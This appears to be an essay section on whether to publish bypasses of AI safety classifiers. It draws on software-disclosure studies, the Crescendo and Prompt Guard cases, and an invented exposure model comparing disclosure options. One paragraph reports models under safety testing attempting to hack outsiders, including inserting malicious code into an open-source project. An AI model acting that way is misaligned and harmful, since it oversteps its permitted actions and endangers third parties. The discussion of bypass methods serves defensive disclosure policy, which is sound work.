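In *Milk or Wine*, published two years after Rescorla's paper, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They used OpenBSD's complete record of code changes to find when each flaw had entered the system, which Rescorla's database didn't reliably show. They then tracked, over seven and a half years, the flaws already present in a May 1998 version.

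Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end. Progress was slow, with half of the reported flaws taking at least 2.6 years to surface. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure with age.

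These results don't refute Rescorla's findings about Windows or Solaris, since OpenBSD's developers put unusual effort into security. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may be due to waning interest. But they showed that finding and fixing flaws can use up the supply, at least in a program whose old code mostly stays the same. In the last OpenBSD version they studied, 61% of the code had not changed since 1998.

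The comparison works better for some guard bypasses than for others. There are only so many simple ways to change how a text is written, so a maker can work through them. Protect AI's second detector resisted most of the character-level methods that Hackett and colleagues tried. There are far more ways to reword a request or give it a respectable purpose, and Qwen3Guard's poor results on Young's new prompts suggest that a maker can't count on covering them all. Retraining also changes the whole model, so a new version can miss something the old one caught, whereas a patch to OpenBSD usually leaves the rest of the code alone.

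If this is right, publishing a new character-level method can help defenders permanently, because the maker can remove that weakness from future versions. The maker learns much less from one more successful rewording, although a large collection could still be useful for training.

### How attacks change after publication and patching

Rescorla inferred the effects of disclosure from a model. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how often attackers targeted software flaws. On average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch.

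The pattern changed when Arora and colleagues accounted for the time since publication and patching. Attacks on a secret flaw slowly increased until somebody published it, then rapidly decreased. After a maker patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell at first and then gradually rose. After a maker patched an unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

Both sides can use these findings. The decline in attacks after publication counts against the view that publication always invites them. The jump in attacks after a surprise patch suggests that attackers learn from the patch itself. SC Media quotes Mador, a researcher at the security company Trustwave, saying that attackers can reverse engineer a patch and build a working attack even if nobody publishes an example.

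When the maker of an open guard releases a code fix, it also discloses the bypass to people who never read the original report, because anyone can read the cleaning step and see which alteration it reverses. A retrained release reveals less, since the new weights don't come with a list of the attacks that the maker added to the training data. An attacker could still run many texts through the old and new versions and look for differences.

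The attack counts come from ordinary software, where a patch usually removes the flaw, and they don't measure how many attacks succeeded. After a bypass is published, the operator of a safety classifier would care more about the number of successful attacks than the number of attempts, since an attacker who already has a working bypass may need only one attempt.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on why AI may be different

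Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying the openness of software security. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay had borrowed many arguments from debates about software flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws are unusually well suited to publication, because a maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. AI misuse often exploits people's habits instead. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant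 fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

A guard model is software, so the argument about habits doesn't apply to it directly. But Shevlane and Dafoe also asked whether a weakness is part of a system's foundations or a superficial change can remove it, and whether one party can impose the repair. The owner of a hosted filter can impose a repair, but an open guard is more like their example of master-key locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Replacing a guard model costs much less than replacing locks, but somebody still has to do it for each application.

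Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication makes the most difference to people who can use a method but couldn't have discovered it, a group they place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. They were answering people who thought that withholding research achieved little, and they replied that one should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, had argued that malicious people would easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the danger. Two master's students at Brown University had reproduced GPT-2 to demonstrate that OpenAI's delay in releasing it was futile.

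They also rejected the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned that way, everyone would publish. They suggested asking instead which rule the whole field should follow.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes a jailbreak of an OpenAI model, sides with the GPT-2 critics. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, but they argue that concealing the method would do little for security because anyone who can write a prompt can use it. This confuses ease of use with ease of discovery, and publishing a method helps attackers most when it is easy to use but hard to discover.

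For the simplest guard bypasses, a better reply is that most people who could use one could also find it, since trying a few small changes to a prompt takes no technical skill. How many of them would bother to try is a separate question.

Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about freely available detectors is also relevant to safety classifiers. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. Attackers can therefore use an open detector to pick out the material that gets past it. But the maker can train on the same material if somebody sends it, which is a reason to report bypasses to the maker even when publishing them is unwise.

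### An invented example

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) attributes disagreements about publishing to different beliefs and values. An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on a single belief about how many attackers would learn the method even if it weren't published.

Suppose 1,000 deployments use a guard with the same flaw, and 5% of attackers know how to exploit it. Define exposure as the share of attackers who know the method multiplied by the number of vulnerable deployments:

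0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

A researcher then publishes the bypass. Half of all attackers now know it, and 40% of deployments update, which leaves 600 vulnerable:

0.50 × 600 = 300.

Exposure is six times as high as before. Publication would break even only if at least 90% of deployments updated, leaving no more than 100 vulnerable. That seems unachievable for a guard like Prompt Guard, whose users don't get automatic updates.

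Now suppose half of the attackers would soon have found the method on their own. If the researcher stays silent, nobody updates, and exposure rises to 0.50 × 1,000 = 500. Publication keeps it at 300. Even if half of the remaining attackers also learned the method from the publication, so that 75% knew it, exposure would be 450.

In general, let *k*₀ be the share of attackers who would know the method without publication, *k*₁ the share who know it after publication, and *u* the share of deployments that update. Publication reduces exposure if

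*k*₁ (1 − *u*) < *k*₀.

If half of attackers know the method after publication and 40% of deployments have been updated, publishing is the better choice when more than 30% of attackers would have known the method anyway.

The comparison also depends on how soon attackers would have found the method on their own. With publication, exposure is 300 a month, or 3,600 over a year. Without it, exposure is 50 a month until attackers find the method and 500 a month after that. The yearly totals are equal if attackers find it after about 5.3 months. If they would take longer, not publishing is better over the year, even though half of them eventually find it. This calculation favours publication because it assumes that 40% of deployments update immediately, whereas exposure is 500 on the day of publication, before anyone has updated.

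The example treats all attackers and deployments as alike, but they differ. It counts an operator who can't update as vulnerable even if they have removed their agent's ability to send payments, though a bypass could then do much less damage. If publication prompts many operators to take such steps, the example underestimates the value of publishing.

### Whether attackers have used published bypasses

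Real attacks would be the best evidence of how fast a published method spreads. To provide that evidence, an incident report would have to show that a guard was running, that it let the attack through, and that the attacker's method was already public. An ordinary report of a successful prompt injection may show none of this, because the application may have had no guard. Such reports show that attackers are interested in prompt injection, but not that a published paper helped them.

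An incident during safety testing in 2026 shows how easily a disabled classifier can be mistaken for a bypassed one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models under test by the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI explained that the institute had disabled the classifiers for cyberattacks to measure what the models could do without them, so this was not a bypass.

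The OECD's record of the Prompt Guard flaw lists no actual harm, and Microsoft's account of Crescendo describes no criminal use. These sources are too narrow to settle the question, because each covers a single finding and neither surveys attacks. Real attacks could also go unreported, since operators may not notice a bypass. To trace an attack to a published method, someone would have to keep the attack's text and compare it with published methods.

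Ordinary software provides better evidence on how attackers respond to working examples. Rescorla cites a study by Browne and colleagues that found relatively few intrusions when only a description of a flaw was available, and a dramatic increase once there were tools to exploit it. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes how Trustwave set up decoy servers in six countries to imitate five business products. The servers recorded traffic from more than 38,000 internet addresses, and attack code arrived within days to weeks after a working example was published.

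Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* also describes a strong link between published attack code and real attacks. It adds that some of the link may arise because published code helps antivirus companies write signatures, which makes defenders better at noticing attacks that were already happening.

Guard bypasses could spread faster than software exploits because some require no code. But they may be less profitable, since the attacker still has to get something valuable out of the main model. The software studies make it reasonable to expect that attackers will copy useful published bypasses, but we can't use those studies to predict how often.

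### Four ways to handle a bypass

A researcher can publish everything immediately, publish everything after a delay, publish results without working examples, or share the details privately with makers. The table extends the invented example to all four options. The last column covers the case where half of the attackers know the method whatever the researcher does.

| Choice | Attackers who learn the method | Deployments that update | Exposure | Exposure if half of attackers know anyway |
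|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 5% | 0% | 50 | 500 |
| Share privately among makers | 5% | 10% | 45 | 450 |
| Publish results without examples | 15% | 30% | 105 | 350 |
| Publish everything at once | 50% | 40% | 300 | 300 |
| Publish everything after a delay | 50% | 60% | 200 | 200 |

The percentages are guesses, and other guesses would change the ranking. But secrecy does well when few attackers would find the method by themselves, because it keeps the number who know it small. If many would find it anyway, only the number of updates matters, so private sharing does almost as badly as silence.

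Full publication lets anyone check the finding, add the altered prompts to a test set and see whether a repair works. Mador made a similar point about software, warning that withholding examples can hinder defenders trying to build accurate detection, while attackers carry on without the examples. The drawback is that until a repair exists, every deployment is vulnerable and the method is public.

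Delaying publication shortens that period if the maker uses the time to prepare a fix. Such delays are normal for ordinary software. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined 312 flaws in Java software and found that most makers released a fix before announcing the flaw. However, details can leak during the delay. Willison (2026) describes a leak during the coordinated disclosure of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, that put working attacks into circulation the night before the fix.

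Delaying publication suits hosted filters better than open guards. The owner of a hosted filter can repair it during the delay without telling anyone. The maker of an open guard has to persuade developers to install a new version without explaining what is wrong with the old one, and many will wait until they hear a reason. In the table, 60% of deployments update after a delay, which assumes that a repair is ready when the bypass is published and that publication prompts people to install it. During the delay, users have no protection from attackers who already know the method.

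Researchers who publish results without examples differ on whether to notify makers. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested commercial chat models. Its researcher withheld the successful prompts but offered them to other researchers on request, and notified no maker because the general techniques were already well known. For *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the researchers gave makers at least six weeks' notice and withheld details. They also watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, to confirm that it took substantial work.

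Withholding examples protects users only if the rest of the paper doesn't reveal the method, so trying to rebuild the attack without them is a sensible check. The bypass Robust Intelligence found was so simple that a general description might have been enough to reproduce it. In that case, withholding the prompts would have made the result harder to verify and done little to slow attackers. Withholding examples makes more sense for attacks that depend on specialised software or a long search, where an example saves the attacker most of the work.

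Private sharing can work well among companies that run their own filters. When Microsoft discovered the Crescendo attack, it sent the technical findings to other AI vendors so they could check whether they were affected and decide what to do. It then published an account of the attack. If the findings had stayed private, developers running open models and guards might never have learned of it.

Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, object to letting a company rely solely on its own judgement to govern a tool that can find thousands of exploitable flaws. Sharing bypasses privately raises a smaller version of the same problem. The companies that know about a weakness can choose not to repair it, and the operators who depend on the guard can't object because they never hear about the decision.

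If a bypass of an open guard takes skill to find, it seems best for the researcher to tell the maker and known distributors first, then publish which versions are affected, how much detection fell in tests, and any temporary protection. It also seems best to share working examples only with people who are building or testing a fix. If the bypass is trivial, withholding the examples does little good, and a short delay followed by full publication is easier to defend.
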